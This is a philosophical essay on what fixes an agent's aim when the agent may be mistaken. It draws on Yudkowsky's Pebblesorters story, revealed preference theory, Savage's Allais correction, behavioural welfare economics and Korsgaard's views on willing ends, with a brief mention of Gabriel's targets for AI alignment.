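# What settles an agent's aim when the agent can be mistaken about what is best

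## The question and the terms it needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. An agent's aim is what it is trying to achieve. Philosophers of mind and action disagree about what makes it true that an agent has one aim rather than another. The disagreement usually makes no practical difference, because people tend to choose what they say they want. It matters when an agent chooses something, sincerely says that this was its aim, and still seems to have made a mistake.

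*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, is a short story about agents who can be mistaken about what is best. The Pebblesorters are a species that cares only about building "correct" heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They think that eating, mating and trading are justified only for the sake of the heaps, yet none of them can say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps are mostly small, with sizes like 23 and 29, and they are unsure about larger ones. Then a leader named Biko builds a heap of 91 pebbles and proclaims it correct, and his admirers build many more. Over the following centuries, the best-educated Pebblesorters come to feel that 91 is incorrect. Eventually the Pebblesorters scatter every heap of that size, including Biko's original, made of 91 gemstones of different types and colours.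 They feel some regret, but no later civilisation seriously doubts that 91 is incorrect.

Yudkowsky never states the pattern, but the sizes that the Pebblesorters accept (7, 13, 19, 23, 29, 101, 103) are all prime, meaning that each is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide evenly. Biko's 91 pebbles can be laid out in seven rows of thirteen, so 91 is not prime. The mistake is easy to make because 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which are the quickest factors to check. Two countries also fight a nuclear war over the size 1957. The war ends when a philosopher exhibits a heap of 103 and a heap of 19 side by side, which shows that 1957 is not prime, since 19 × 103 = 1957. Anyone looking for that factor by trial would first have to rule out 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. At least one early reader missed the primes until another reader's comment mentioned them.

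### What Biko was trying to make

Biko built a heap of 91 and called it correct, as far as anyone can tell sincerely. Judging by either what he built or what he said, he was trying to make heaps like that one. Yet he seems to have failed at something, which would mean that his aim excluded the heap he built and praised.

The small heaps fit more than one pattern, so they don't settle whether Biko was after prime heaps. He can't have thought of his aim in those terms, because the Pebblesorters haven't worked out what their correct heaps have in common. If he was after primes, it must be because something else about him, perhaps the intuition by which he accepted 23 and 29, followed the primes and went wrong at 91. But he may have had a different standard, by which a heap is correct if nobody can divide it into two or more equal groups of two, three or five. By that standard, 7, 13, 23 and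 29 pass, 8 and 9 fail, and 91 passes. If that was Biko's standard, he made no mistake, and the people who scattered his heaps were pursuing something else.

Readers' comments on the story raise a related difficulty. One reader wondered what would happen if a Pebblesorter came to understand primes, and guessed that many would feel their civilisation had lost its point. Another expected them to be delighted, because they could now calculate which heaps were correct and stop fighting about it. The second reader took the aim to be having correct heaps, while the first reader's guess makes more sense if the Pebblesorters also cared about the searching. Nothing in the story shows which aim they had.

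Some Pebblesorters, whom Yudkowsky calls Heap Relativists, deny that there was any mistake. They argue that opinion about heaps has wandered at random, and that each age gets an illusion of progress by condemning the ages that differed from it. They cite the continuing disagreement over large heaps as proof. If a critic points to 13, which no Pebblesorter can bring himself to doubt, they reply that finding 13 persuasive is one more convention. On their view, heaps of 91 came into fashion and went out again, and there was no further fact for Biko to be wrong about.

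Disagreement among the Pebblesorters is weak evidence that heap sizes have no correct answer. They would quarrel more over 1957 than over 13 even if every size had a definite answer, since large numbers are harder to factor. And if their opinions only drifted at random, that would not explain why setting two small heaps side by side should end a war. The Relativists can reply that being moved by such a display is itself a local habit, and it is hard to see what would change their minds. But a more modest position doesn't depend on their scepticism. Perhaps the modern Pebblesorters do aim at primes, and can be wrong about 1957, while Biko, three thousand years earlier, aimed at something different. Ruling this out requires a fact about Biko, and the verdict of his distant descendants is at best indirect evidence of one.

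Yudkowsky was arguing against the belief that any sufficiently intelligent machine would see at once which heaps were correct. His Pebblesorters imagine that Biko had built a machine with a fixed scoring rule that rewards heaps of 91, and they assume it would outgrow the rule and move on to 101 or 103. They are wrong, because such a machine could learn everything about the factors of 91 and still build heaps of 91. Biko's heaps are the same size as the machine's, but only his look like a mistake. If that impression is right, the heaps alone cannot explain the difference.

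### Aim, choice and avowal

Philosophers also use "goal" and "end" for what this report calls an aim. An agent makes a choice by taking one of the options open to it, as when Biko puts down 91 pebbles rather than 89. An agent makes a decision by making up its mind, which can happen long before it acts and sometimes never leads to an act. An avowal is a sincere first-person statement of what the speaker wants or intends.

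Strictly, "this heap is correct" is a claim about a heap. We can infer from it what Biko wanted only because he also wanted correct heaps, as every Pebblesorter would say they do. Even if he is right that he wants correct heaps, he may be mistaken about which heaps are correct.

Choices have a similar gap. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, the same event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, you intentionally turn on the light but do not intentionally alert the burglar, even if there is only one event. Likewise, Biko intentionally built a heap of 91 but did not intentionally build a heap that divides into sevens, though his heap does. He succeeded in building a heap of 91 but may have failed to build a correct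 heap, so pointing at the heap and saying that he chose it does little to settle what he was aiming at.

### Three kinds of mistake

Anscombe and Davidson took from Aristotle an account of practical reasoning with two premises. One corresponds to the agent's goal and the other to the agent's view of how to attain it, and the action follows from the two together. Something can go wrong with either premise, or after both are in place.

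A man wants to visit a friend in hospital and boards the number 12 bus, which stopped going there last month. His aim is sound, and he boarded the bus he meant to board. He has made a mistake about means, a false belief about what would achieve his aim.

A mistake in performance is doing something other than what one intended. For example, a woman means to message her sister but taps her manager's name, though she has no false belief about which name is whose. Yudkowsky's story seems to contain a mistake of this kind. In the original text, the philosopher who ended the war came from Y'not'ha-nthlei, and his argument persuades "even" Y'not'ha-nthlei to give way. In the edited text, Read the Sequences' *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, the other country, Y'ha-nthlei, gives way, which makes better sense of the "even".

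The third case, a mistake about the end, is harder to describe neutrally. A mother wants to treat her two children fairly, and for years she gives them the same help with schoolwork, although only one of them struggles. She later concludes that this was never fair. She knew how much help she was giving, and she gave what she intended. If her later view is right, she had been wrong about what her own aim included. The term also covers being wrong about what is worth pursuing, as when someone wants a promotion for a decade and it turns out not to have been worth wanting.

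Biko's error, if he made one, looks most like the mother's. He did not miscount, he had no false belief about what piling up pebbles does, and he approved of the finished heap when he saw it. Calling his error a mistake about means, on the ground that he wanted a prime heap and falsely believed that 91 pebbles would give him one, assumes that he wanted a prime heap, which is the point in dispute. How we classify a mistake can depend on what the aim was, so we cannot always use the classification to find the aim.

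### Settling an aim and being evidence for it

To settle an agent's aim is to make it true that the agent has that aim. Evidence for an aim only gives others, or the agent, a reason to believe that the agent has it. A declarative sentence can do either. Someone who says "I promise to come" in the right circumstances has promised by saying so. Someone who says "It rained here last night" may provide excellent evidence of rain, but saying so didn't make it rain, and the speaker may be wrong.

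Biko's proclamation could have made heaps of 91 correct, or it could have been a claim that they already were. A king who proclaims the length of the royal yard cannot be mistaken, because the yard is whatever length he proclaims, but an astronomer who announces that a planet has four moons can be, however great her authority. If Biko was making a law, heaps of 91 were correct until somebody repealed it. The later Pebblesorters plainly treat his proclamation as a factual claim that he got wrong. A similar question arises about his choice to build the heap. It may have made 91 part of his aim, or it may have been evidence, perhaps misleading, of an aim he already had.

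Yudkowsky's *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics* (2008), published two days after the story, reuses the number 1957, this time as the product of 19 and 103. One calculator displays 1959, while the others display 1957. Why call the first one wrong, and not merely different? The majority is good evidence, but it does not settle the answer. If a hundred calculators each err a tenth of the time, none of them can be the standard. Physics does not settle it either, because the faulty calculator obeys physical law too. Yudkowsky's answer is that the faulty calculator has departed from the computation its user had in mind. This works for calculators because their users' purposes supply the standard. Biko has no user, so if he fell short of a standard, it has to come from somewhere else.

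Yudkowsky then imagines two people, Bob and Sally, who disagree about which wire to cut on a bomb, though both think they are following the same rule. One of them may have misapplied the rule, as when someone makes a mistake in multiplication. One may have a false belief about the wiring. Or they may mean different rules by the same name, in which case both could be right about their own. A commenter whom others address as Richard asked which facts would distinguish meaning different rules from misapplying the same one. Another commenter proposed showing the person the error, since someone who had miscalculated would then calculate correctly. Richard answered that Bob might reach different conclusions depending on which corrections he met, and might stick to whichever conclusion he reached. He also worried that under this test nobody could be stubbornly wrong, because an agent whom no argument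 could move would count as following its own rule perfectly.

### The error requirement

Richard's worry is close to the error requirement, a general demand that an account of aims leave room for the agent to fail by the standard its aim sets. The requirement still needs an argument, and the usual one is that an aim would guide nobody if nothing could count as missing it.

The demand also comes in different strengths. The weakest version requires only that an agent can slip. Even a Heap Relativist can grant that if Biko had tried to make a heap of 91, miscounted and got 90, he would have failed. It is much less obvious that he could count correctly, approve of the result and still have failed. Richard's stubborn agent is a harder case still, because it would go on approving of its result no matter what anyone showed it. An account of aims might allow for slips but rule out the other mistakes,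 and its defenders would then have to say whether this is a flaw in the account or a discovery about aims. It would be unfair to decide against them on the story alone. Readers who have spotted the primes know something Biko did not, and they may be convinced he was wrong partly because they read their own pattern into his heaps.

Philosophers have proposed at least seven answers to the question of what settles an aim:

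- The agent's choices settle it, so that Biko was after whatever the heaps he actually built show him to have preferred.
- An agent acquires an aim by deciding to pursue something.
- What the agent sincerely says it wants is what it wants.
- Every agent is after what is really best for it, whatever it takes that to be.
- The aim consists in the agent's dispositions, that is, in what it would do in various circumstances, including ones that never arise (nobody, for instance, showed Biko his pebbles in seven rows of thirteen).
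- A state of mind has a particular aim because of its functional role, the pattern of causes and effects that connects it with perceptions, beliefs and movements.
- The agent has whichever aim makes the best sense of its conduct as something done for reasons.

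## Aims as what an agent's choices reveal

Economists have worked out the first answer, that choices settle aims, in the most detail. They speak more of preferences than of aims, and a preference ranks one option above another. On the strict version of the view, saying that a diner prefers soup to salad just means that she takes soup when she could have had salad. The ranking her choices display is all there is to her aims, so her choices cannot fail to match them.

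In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) traces the idea to a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Economists at the time explained what people bought by assuming that each person ranks bundles of goods. Nobody could observe this ranking, and Samuelson set out to get the same predictions about demand without it, from a restriction on purchases alone.

### Building a ranking from choices

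Economists call Samuelson's restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. If an agent chooses x when y is available, the agent never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a diner makes three choices:

| Choice | What she could have | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | soup, salad, pie | soup |
| 2 | salad, pie | salad |
| 3 | soup, pie | soup |

The first choice puts soup above the other two dishes, and the second puts salad above pie. The ranking is therefore soup, salad, pie, which also fits the third choice. It predicts that she will take soup from a menu of soup and salad. If she takes salad instead, no ranking of the three dishes fits all four choices, because the first requires soup above salad and the fourth requires salad above soup.

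Samuelson worked with prices. Suppose bread costs £1 and cheese £2, and a shopper spends £10 on six loaves and two cheeses. Two loaves and four cheeses would have cost the same, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. Next month cheese costs £3, and she pays £14 for the second basket. The first would have cost only £12, so she has broken the axiom.

The weak axiom compares options only two at a time, so it allows some sets of choices that no ranking fits. For example, a diner can choose soup over salad, salad over pie and pie over soup, each from a menu of two, without violating it. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced a stronger restriction that rules out such cycles. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function, which gives preferred options higher numbers, from a finite list of purchases.

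The diner may have taken the salad because her tastes had changed, or because the soup had gone cold, which makes it a different option. Or perhaps she has no stable ranking. The axiom can reveal inconsistency in her choices, but nothing in the data shows that taking the salad was a mistake. If one of her choices was a mistake, it could as easily have been the first.

Beck distinguishes three things people mean by revealed preference theory. The first is a research programme for building utility functions out of choices, the second is the thesis that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and the third is the thesis that preferences just are patterns in choice. Only the third implies that choices settle what an agent prefers, and it is only about "preference" as a technical term. An economist who holds it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about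 her state of mind. The question about Biko requires extending the view to aims in general, which is further than many of its defenders would go.

### Why stop at choice

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the best-known defence of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economics and psychology address different questions and are tested against different evidence. An economist who says that someone prefers x to y is summarising and predicting choices, so a discovery about the brain cannot refute her. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2006) about an earlier draft, thought this the best part of their case. He compared citing such a discovery against her to claiming that a new study of cats disproves a theorem about prime numbers, but he also thought Gul and Pesendorfer took the point too far.

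They also deny that economists should act as therapists who try to improve people's objectives. An economist who calls somebody's choice a mistake needs a standard to judge it by, and may use their own. Treating people's choices as final guards against that. This risk gives economists a stronger reason to be modest than to conclude that people have no aims beyond their choices.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a choice-based notion of preference. Beck reports her argument that this notion lets economists ignore the psychological process behind a choice, so the theory covers agents who decide in very different ways. Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* adds the example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both days into one consistent ranking,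 we must rank things like "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea on a day with one". But the woman probably never had such a preference in mind. On the first day she just wanted coffee. Thoma concludes that if the ranking isn't in the woman's head, we should take it as a description of what she chooses.

Beck replies that a preference could be a mental state without being conscious. It might be whatever mechanism makes a person take coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. He then imagines that we observe her only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea correctly summarizes the choices we observe, but it is wrong about what she is like, because a meeting would have changed her choice. A defender of the choice view can include the choices she would have made, but those are facts about her dispositions, which no record of her conduct contains.

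Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare economics with physics. Nobody sees an electron, but physicists do not conclude that electrons are only a way of describing instrument readings. By the same reasoning, Samuelson's worry about unobservable rankings would justify only caution about the evidence.

### Romeo's false belief

Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, believes she is dead and drinks poison. In fact she is drugged and about to wake. He chose death when he could have had life with Juliet, but he didn't prefer death to life with her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses this example to argue that we can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the agent believed. If preferences were nothing but choices, Romeo's beliefs would make no difference to what he preferred. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*,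 recommended abandoning the notion of revealed preference.

The objection matters even if we only want to predict what an agent will do. Beck borrows an example from Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi will make bad predictions about what he will eat next.

One reply is to count beliefs among the circumstances of choice. To prefer falafel to kebab is then to choose falafel when one believes that it is falafel. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejected this reply because it brings back the mental states that the theory was meant to eliminate. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes this but argues that it is a small concession, since the theorist needs beliefs only to say what the options were. Preferences can still be patterns of choice among the options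 described in this way.

Thoma requires the description to be consistent with what the agent believes about the available actions and their consequences, provided that those beliefs are consistent with one another. It must also include any feature the agent perceives that affects the choice, meaning that in some situation he would choose differently if he believed the feature absent. Romeo believed that Juliet was dead, so "life with Juliet" was not one of his options. He would have chosen differently if he had believed her alive, so her death belongs in the description, while the colour of the tomb's walls presumably does not. He revealed a preference for death over life without Juliet, which seems the right thing to say about him.

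Beck objects to the second condition. The obvious reason for the description to include Juliet's death and leave out the colour of the walls is that Romeo cared about one and not the other. In that case the theorist is using information about his motives without calling it that. Thoma can answer that whether a feature makes a difference to choice is itself a fact about choice, whatever explains it. That seems fair, but most of these facts concern choices that nobody ever made. The theorist also has to find out what Romeo believed, and we usually infer people's beliefs from their conduct by assuming something about what they want.

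With Thoma's amendment, the view can account for mistakes about means. Romeo acted on a false belief, but his aim was sound by his own standards. Slips are harder to account for. A woman who taps her manager's name when she means to message her sister seems to have chosen to message her manager. A defender can reply that a slip isn't a choice. But it counts as a slip because she intended something else, and we were supposed to be able to tell what she intended from what she chose.

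Hausman also raised an objection based on games, which in economics are situations where the result depends on what several people do. If I move first and you move second, my move depends on how I rank the results that your move might bring about. I never choose among those results, so my choices don't directly show how I rank them. Botond Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) conclude more broadly that choices alone can never show which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data on perfectly rational people. For example, someone might refuse an outcome whenever it is offered and still like it best when it comes about without their choosing it. We dismiss most suggestions of this kind as absurd because of what we assume about people, even though people's choices are compatible with them.

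### The same choice on different menus

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, raised a different difficulty in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket, but she would have taken one if there had been two. Adding an apple that she doesn't take changes her choice between the other apple and nothing, so her choices break the weak axiom, yet she isn't confused. In Sen's other example, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea. You would accept, but if he offered you tea or cocaine you would go home, because you would have learned something about him from the offer.

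Timur Kuran wrote in *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) that when a man joins a riot against the government, he shows that he would rather riot than not. This is a truism, and it does not follow that he wants a new government, since he may think it dangerous to stay out of the riot. When we ask for his aim, we usually want to know whether he wants a new government.

The standard reply to Sen is to describe the options more finely. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so these are different options and the guest is consistent. That is plausible for the apple, but if any change of menu may count as a change in the options, no pattern of choice can break the axiom. The diner discussed earlier took soup when pie was on the menu and salad when it wasn't. We could say that "soup when there is pie" and "soup when there is no pie" are different dishes. Thoma's second condition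 seems to permit this, provided that the diner noticed the missing pie, because its absence apparently affected what she took. To call the guest consistent and the diner inconsistent, a theorist has to judge, on grounds other than their choices, that politeness is a sensible thing to respond to and the absence of pie is not.

Allowing for hidden motives makes it harder to infer an agent's aims from their choices. Suppose a man can watch a film with a disabled stranger or in an empty room. He sits with the stranger when both rooms show the same film, but chooses the empty room when it shows a different one. He seems to want to avoid the stranger and to be using the film as an excuse, but *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) finds that two economic models of such behaviour also allow that he would rather sit with the stranger when all else is equal. In one of the models, we can safely conclude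 only that he prefers one film to the other.

Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant argue in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* that economists cannot avoid including mental preferences in their models alongside observed choices. They would also like economists to study models in which an agent may choose something it does not mentally prefer, as when the guest wants the apple but leaves it.

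### Savage corrects himself

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a challenge to the leading theory of choice under risk, on which a rational agent maximises expected utility: the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability, and added up. The statistician Leonard Savage had built his own version of that theory, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he reported how he had responded to gambles of the kind Allais proposed. He pictured them as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

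| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4. Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1, because it would make him rich for certain, and Gamble 4, because a 10% chance of the large prize looked better than an 11% chance of the smaller one.

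No assignment of utilities allows both preferences. Let the utility of $0 be 0, the utility of $500,000 be *a* and the utility of $2,500,000 be *b*. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that *a* > 0.10*b* + 0.89*a*, which simplifies to 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.10*b* > 0.11*a*, which contradicts the first inequality.

The table shows where the conflict comes from. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble Savage takes, so one of his axioms tells him to ignore them. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. Looking at the problem this way, Savage found that he preferred $500,000 outright to ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and said that he had corrected an error. He granted that preferences are subjective and in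 one sense can't be in error, but he thought that in a subtler sense they can. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, but then reflects that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

This story is a problem for a pure choice view. Savage's first two choices do not break the weak axiom, because the two menus have no gamble in common. A ranking with Gamble 1 above Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 above Gamble 3 fits them. If the weak axiom is the only test, the inconsistency appears only when Savage corrects his choice, because he has then chosen both ways between Gambles 3 and 4.

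Savage thought he had been wrong about what he already preferred. The theorist would contradict him by saying that his tastes had changed, though that would make the record consistent. Savage knew the prizes and the odds from the start, so he wasn't in Romeo's position either. Perhaps the theorist could treat the second choice as the real one, because Savage made it after reflection and would trade a Gamble 4 ticket for a Gamble 3 ticket. The theorist would then be using reflection to decide which of his choices counts. Allais would have rejected the correction, because he thought the original pattern was reasonable. *Physiological utility theory and the neuroeconomics of choice* (Glimcher, Dorris and Bayer, 2005) describes two ways in which economists have responded to challenges like Allais's. Some limited the reach of their theory, and others turned to describing how people actually choose.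 Neither response settles whether Savage had made a mistake.

### Which choices count

Behavioural welfare economists study how to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel rely on the choices themselves as far as they can. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they describe a choice situation by its set of options and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature, such as the order of the options, that may sway the chooser but that an outside evaluator has no reason to care about. They rank x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition. If someone takes cake when the cake comes first in the display and fruit when the fruit does, neither ranks above the other. The ranking is therefore partial, with gaps wherever the choices conflict.

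To fill some of the gaps in an agent's preference ranking, Bernheim and Rangel allow the evaluator to discard choices that the agent made while misunderstanding the options. Their example is an American in London who steps into the road after looking only to the left, although he knows that traffic comes from the right. His step doesn't show that he wanted to be hit. But the evidence for this comes from facts about his attention and perception, so his choices alone no longer settle his aim. Savage's case is less clear. We could treat the percentages and the numbered tickets as two ancillary conditions, or ways of presenting the same choice, and say that he has no settled preference between Gambles 3 and 4. Or we could discard his first answer, but then we need a reason to say that he misunderstood the gambles even though he knew every prize and probability.

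In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian move further away from choice by distinguishing revealed preferences, which rationalise what a person does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They say the two are likely to diverge when people accept a default without actively choosing, when the options are complicated, when people have little experience of them, when a third party is marketing something, and when costs and benefits fall at different times. Retirement saving meets nearly all of these conditions, so a worker who stays at her employer's default contribution rate for ten years may not have revealed much about how she wants to live at seventy.

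Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that economists who correct people's choices picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes, and try to work out what the inner agent wanted. But psychologists have found no such inner agent. Even with unlimited attention, complete self-control and flawless reasoning, the cafeteria customer might still feel more like cake when the cake is in front, and this would break no rule of reasoning. So removing his limitations would not necessarily leave a stable ranking of cake and fruit.

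The charge is stronger against Beshears and his co-authors than against Bernheim and Rangel, who never assume that people have a complete underlying ranking. But the American in London still chose wrongly, so the charge does not show that people can't make mistakes in their choices.

Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, makes a related complaint about philosophers who say that an addict doesn't really want heroin. She compares him with a woman who mistakes a glass of white vinegar for vodka and adds vermouth and olives. We can rightly tell the woman that she doesn't really want to drink it, because only her factual judgement needs correcting. But in one familiar sense, Korsgaard argues, the addict obviously does want heroin. Perhaps he would stop wanting it if he deliberated well, but deliberation is a way of working out what to want, and we can't assume that its result was already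 there as his "real" desire. If Korsgaard is right, Savage may have first formed a preference for Gamble 3 when he studied the table. His first choice could still have been poor, but it would not have misrepresented an existing preference.

The gap between what people choose and what they would choose under better conditions also matters for the design of artificial intelligence. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things with which an AI system might align:

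- instructions, so that the system does what I tell it to do;
- expressed intentions, so that it does what I mean;
- revealed preferences, so that it does what my behaviour shows I prefer;
- informed preferences, so that it does what I would want if I were rational and informed;
- interest or well-being, so that it does what is objectively best for me;
- values, so that it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it.

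Gabriel notes that revealed preferences are practical to use, since a machine can observe behaviour and respond to it quickly. But many different sets of preferences would fit the same behaviour, and people's ordinary choices reveal little about what they would want in rare emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction, and some want to harm others. People who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. Using informed preferences would remove some of these errors, but it would require the designer to filter what people actually do. Informed preferences could also still be harmful, because on David Hume's view a fully informed person who reasons perfectly about means can have any end. Gabriel is asking what a machine ought to serve rather than what settles a person's aim, but he faces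 the same difficulty as the welfare economists, which is that any standard for correcting choices has to come from outside them.

### Biko's heap as a choice

Biko built a heap of 91 when he could have built one of 89, so on the strict view he preferred 91. His earlier heaps of 23 and 29 don't conflict with that. He didn't miscount, so on this view he made no mistake, whatever later Pebblesorters did with his heap.

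Thoma's version leaves a little more room for Biko to be mistaken. Biko believed that his heap was correct, and presumably he would not have built it otherwise, so the option he chose was "a heap of 91 that is correct". His choice then reveals a preference for correct heaps, and he was mistaken if 91 isn't one. But we can't tell from his choice what he meant by "correct". He seems to have wanted something that 91 lacked if he would have scattered the heap himself on seeing it in seven rows of thirteen, but perhaps not if he wouldn't have cared. We can't tell how he would have reacted from the choices he actually made.

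## Aims as what an agent decides to pursue

On Sunday a woman decides to go running before work every day that week. On Tuesday it rains and she stays in bed. It seems more natural to say that she gave herself an aim on Sunday and failed to act on it than to say only that she preferred to stay in bed. The first description fits the view that an agent acquires an aim by an act of will. If her choices settled her aims, we could give only the second.

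### Deciding, wanting and intending

Immanuel Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means in his power, so far as reason governs what he does. Willing an end is more than wanting it. Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, gives the example of someone who values world peace but believes the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. He can reasonably go on valuing peace while doing nothing to bring it about. If he had willed it, he would have to accept the slaughter or give up the aim.

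Finlay then asks what sort of state willing is. The most plausible version of the view is that a decision settles an aim by leaving the agent with an intention, which lasts from the decision until the action. Willing can't be the act of deciding, which is over in a moment, while an aim may last for years. It can't be the effort of acting either, because someone who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow makes no such effort until the morning.

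Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains what intentions do for people who have to plan. Suppose a man decides on Monday to visit his sister on Saturday. Unless something important changes, he stops considering whether to go. He has to work out how to get there, and he turns down a party on Saturday night because it would clash with the trip. If he merely wanted to see his sister, he could also want to go to the party and leave the conflict unresolved. This is why Bratman calls intentions commitments, but he denies that intending to do something automatically gives one a reason to do it. If it did, people could create reasons for foolish acts just by intending them.

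Ruth Chang thinks that commitments can create reasons, but only when the reasons one already has don't settle the choice. Suppose a student concludes that neither law nor philosophy would be the better career for her. Chang would call the two careers "on a par" rather than equal, since a slightly higher salary in law wouldn't decide the matter. By committing herself to philosophy, the student gives herself a new reason to pursue it. She may be wrong to think that her earlier reasons left the choice open. If they did, she could have committed herself to either career without making a mistake.

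An agent may also have aims it has not decided on in this sense. Suppose a man believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he won't do. He also thinks there is a tiny chance he could make it by bicycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) suggests that he can rationally aim to arrive on time without intending to arrive on time. A defender of the decision view could reply that he has at least decided to try.

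### Korsgaard's argument

Most philosophers find it uncontroversial that reason requires us to take the means to our ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) asks what gives this requirement, known as the instrumental principle, its authority over us. She criticizes, among others, followers of David Hume, who explain actions by desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. She argues that they can explain how the principle moves people but not how it guides them.

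Her example, which Sinhababu (2011) discusses at length in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, is Howard, a man in his thirties who will not live past fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He has no secret wish to die young, and he hasn't miscalculated. He even agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needle.

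The argument runs as follows:

1. A requirement to take the means to one's aims can guide an agent only if the agent can violate it.
2. Suppose that an agent's aim is whatever the agent actually pursues.
3. Howard does not take what he knows to be the means to a long life. So he isn't pursuing a long life, and by step 2 a long life isn't his aim.
4. The same holds for anyone who knowingly fails to take the means to something, so nobody can violate the requirement.
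5. Therefore, if there is such a requirement, having an aim must be more than pursuing something.

A person who drinks petrol because she believes it is gin doesn't violate the requirement in the relevant sense, since she is only mistaken about means. Korsgaard is looking for a failure that remains when the agent has no false beliefs.

Howard isn't quite the example Korsgaard needs, because he may never have made living past fifty his aim. He agrees that a long life would be better, but he can agree without deciding to pursue one. Korsgaard also has a more suitable case, a woman who has resolved to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when it is time to ride. The woman did give herself an aim, and she seems to have failed by its standard.

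Step 5 doesn't say what else an aim requires, and this further requirement need not be an act of will. Sinhababu, who defends Hume's approach, distinguishes how strongly a person wants something in general from how strongly the desire moves him at a given moment. Howard can picture the needle much more vividly than he can picture himself as a happy sixty-year-old, so his fear moves him more than his desire for a long life does, even though he wants a long life more than he wants to avoid the needle. On this account, Howard acts irrationally and fails to pursue something he really wants, though he hasn't decided to pursue it.

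In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argues that having an aim requires the will. To will an end is to make a kind of law for oneself that still applies when one is later tempted to do something else. If a person always let difficulty or dread derail her, she would never really will anything, and different desires would control what she did at different times. Finlay replies that this shows only that one mustn't give in every time, much as one should brush one's teeth but can skip a night. He also doubts that past resolutions bind us. A child who resolves never to make his future children eat vegetables, and never consciously retracts the resolution, isn't irrational if he grows up and makes his daughter eat hers. If decisions settle aims, then, some must lapse without the agent ever revoking them, and Korsgaard's account needs a rule for when this happens.

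### What sort of error must be possible?

Step 1 is a version of the error requirement. How much it demands depends on what sort of violation has to be possible. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes three readings of the requirement, which Fix, in *The Error Condition* (2019), sets out and criticises:

- On the logical reading, an agent is subject to a principle only if some kind of action would violate it, whether or not this agent could ever perform that action.
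- On the weak imperatival reading, this agent must also be able to perform such an action, but it doesn't matter why. A false belief would do.
- On the strong imperatival reading, the agent must be able to commit a genuinely practical error, which does not derive from faulty reasoning about what is true.

Korsgaard's argument depends on the strong reading. The woman who confuses petrol with gin fails to take the means to a gin and tonic, even if her aim is whatever she is pursuing. If that failure counted as a violation, step 4 would be false.

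Lavin argues that the strong reading conflicts with constitutivism, the view that the nature of agency determines the standards for action. For example, anyone adding 36 and 18 should get 54 because of what adding is. Similarly, constitutivists think that being able to act is partly being able to follow the instrumental principle. But on the strong reading, Lavin says, being able to act is also partly being able to violate it, so the nature of agency no more commits us to following the principle than to violating it. This is awkward for Korsgaard, who wants to derive the principle's authority from what it is to be an agent.

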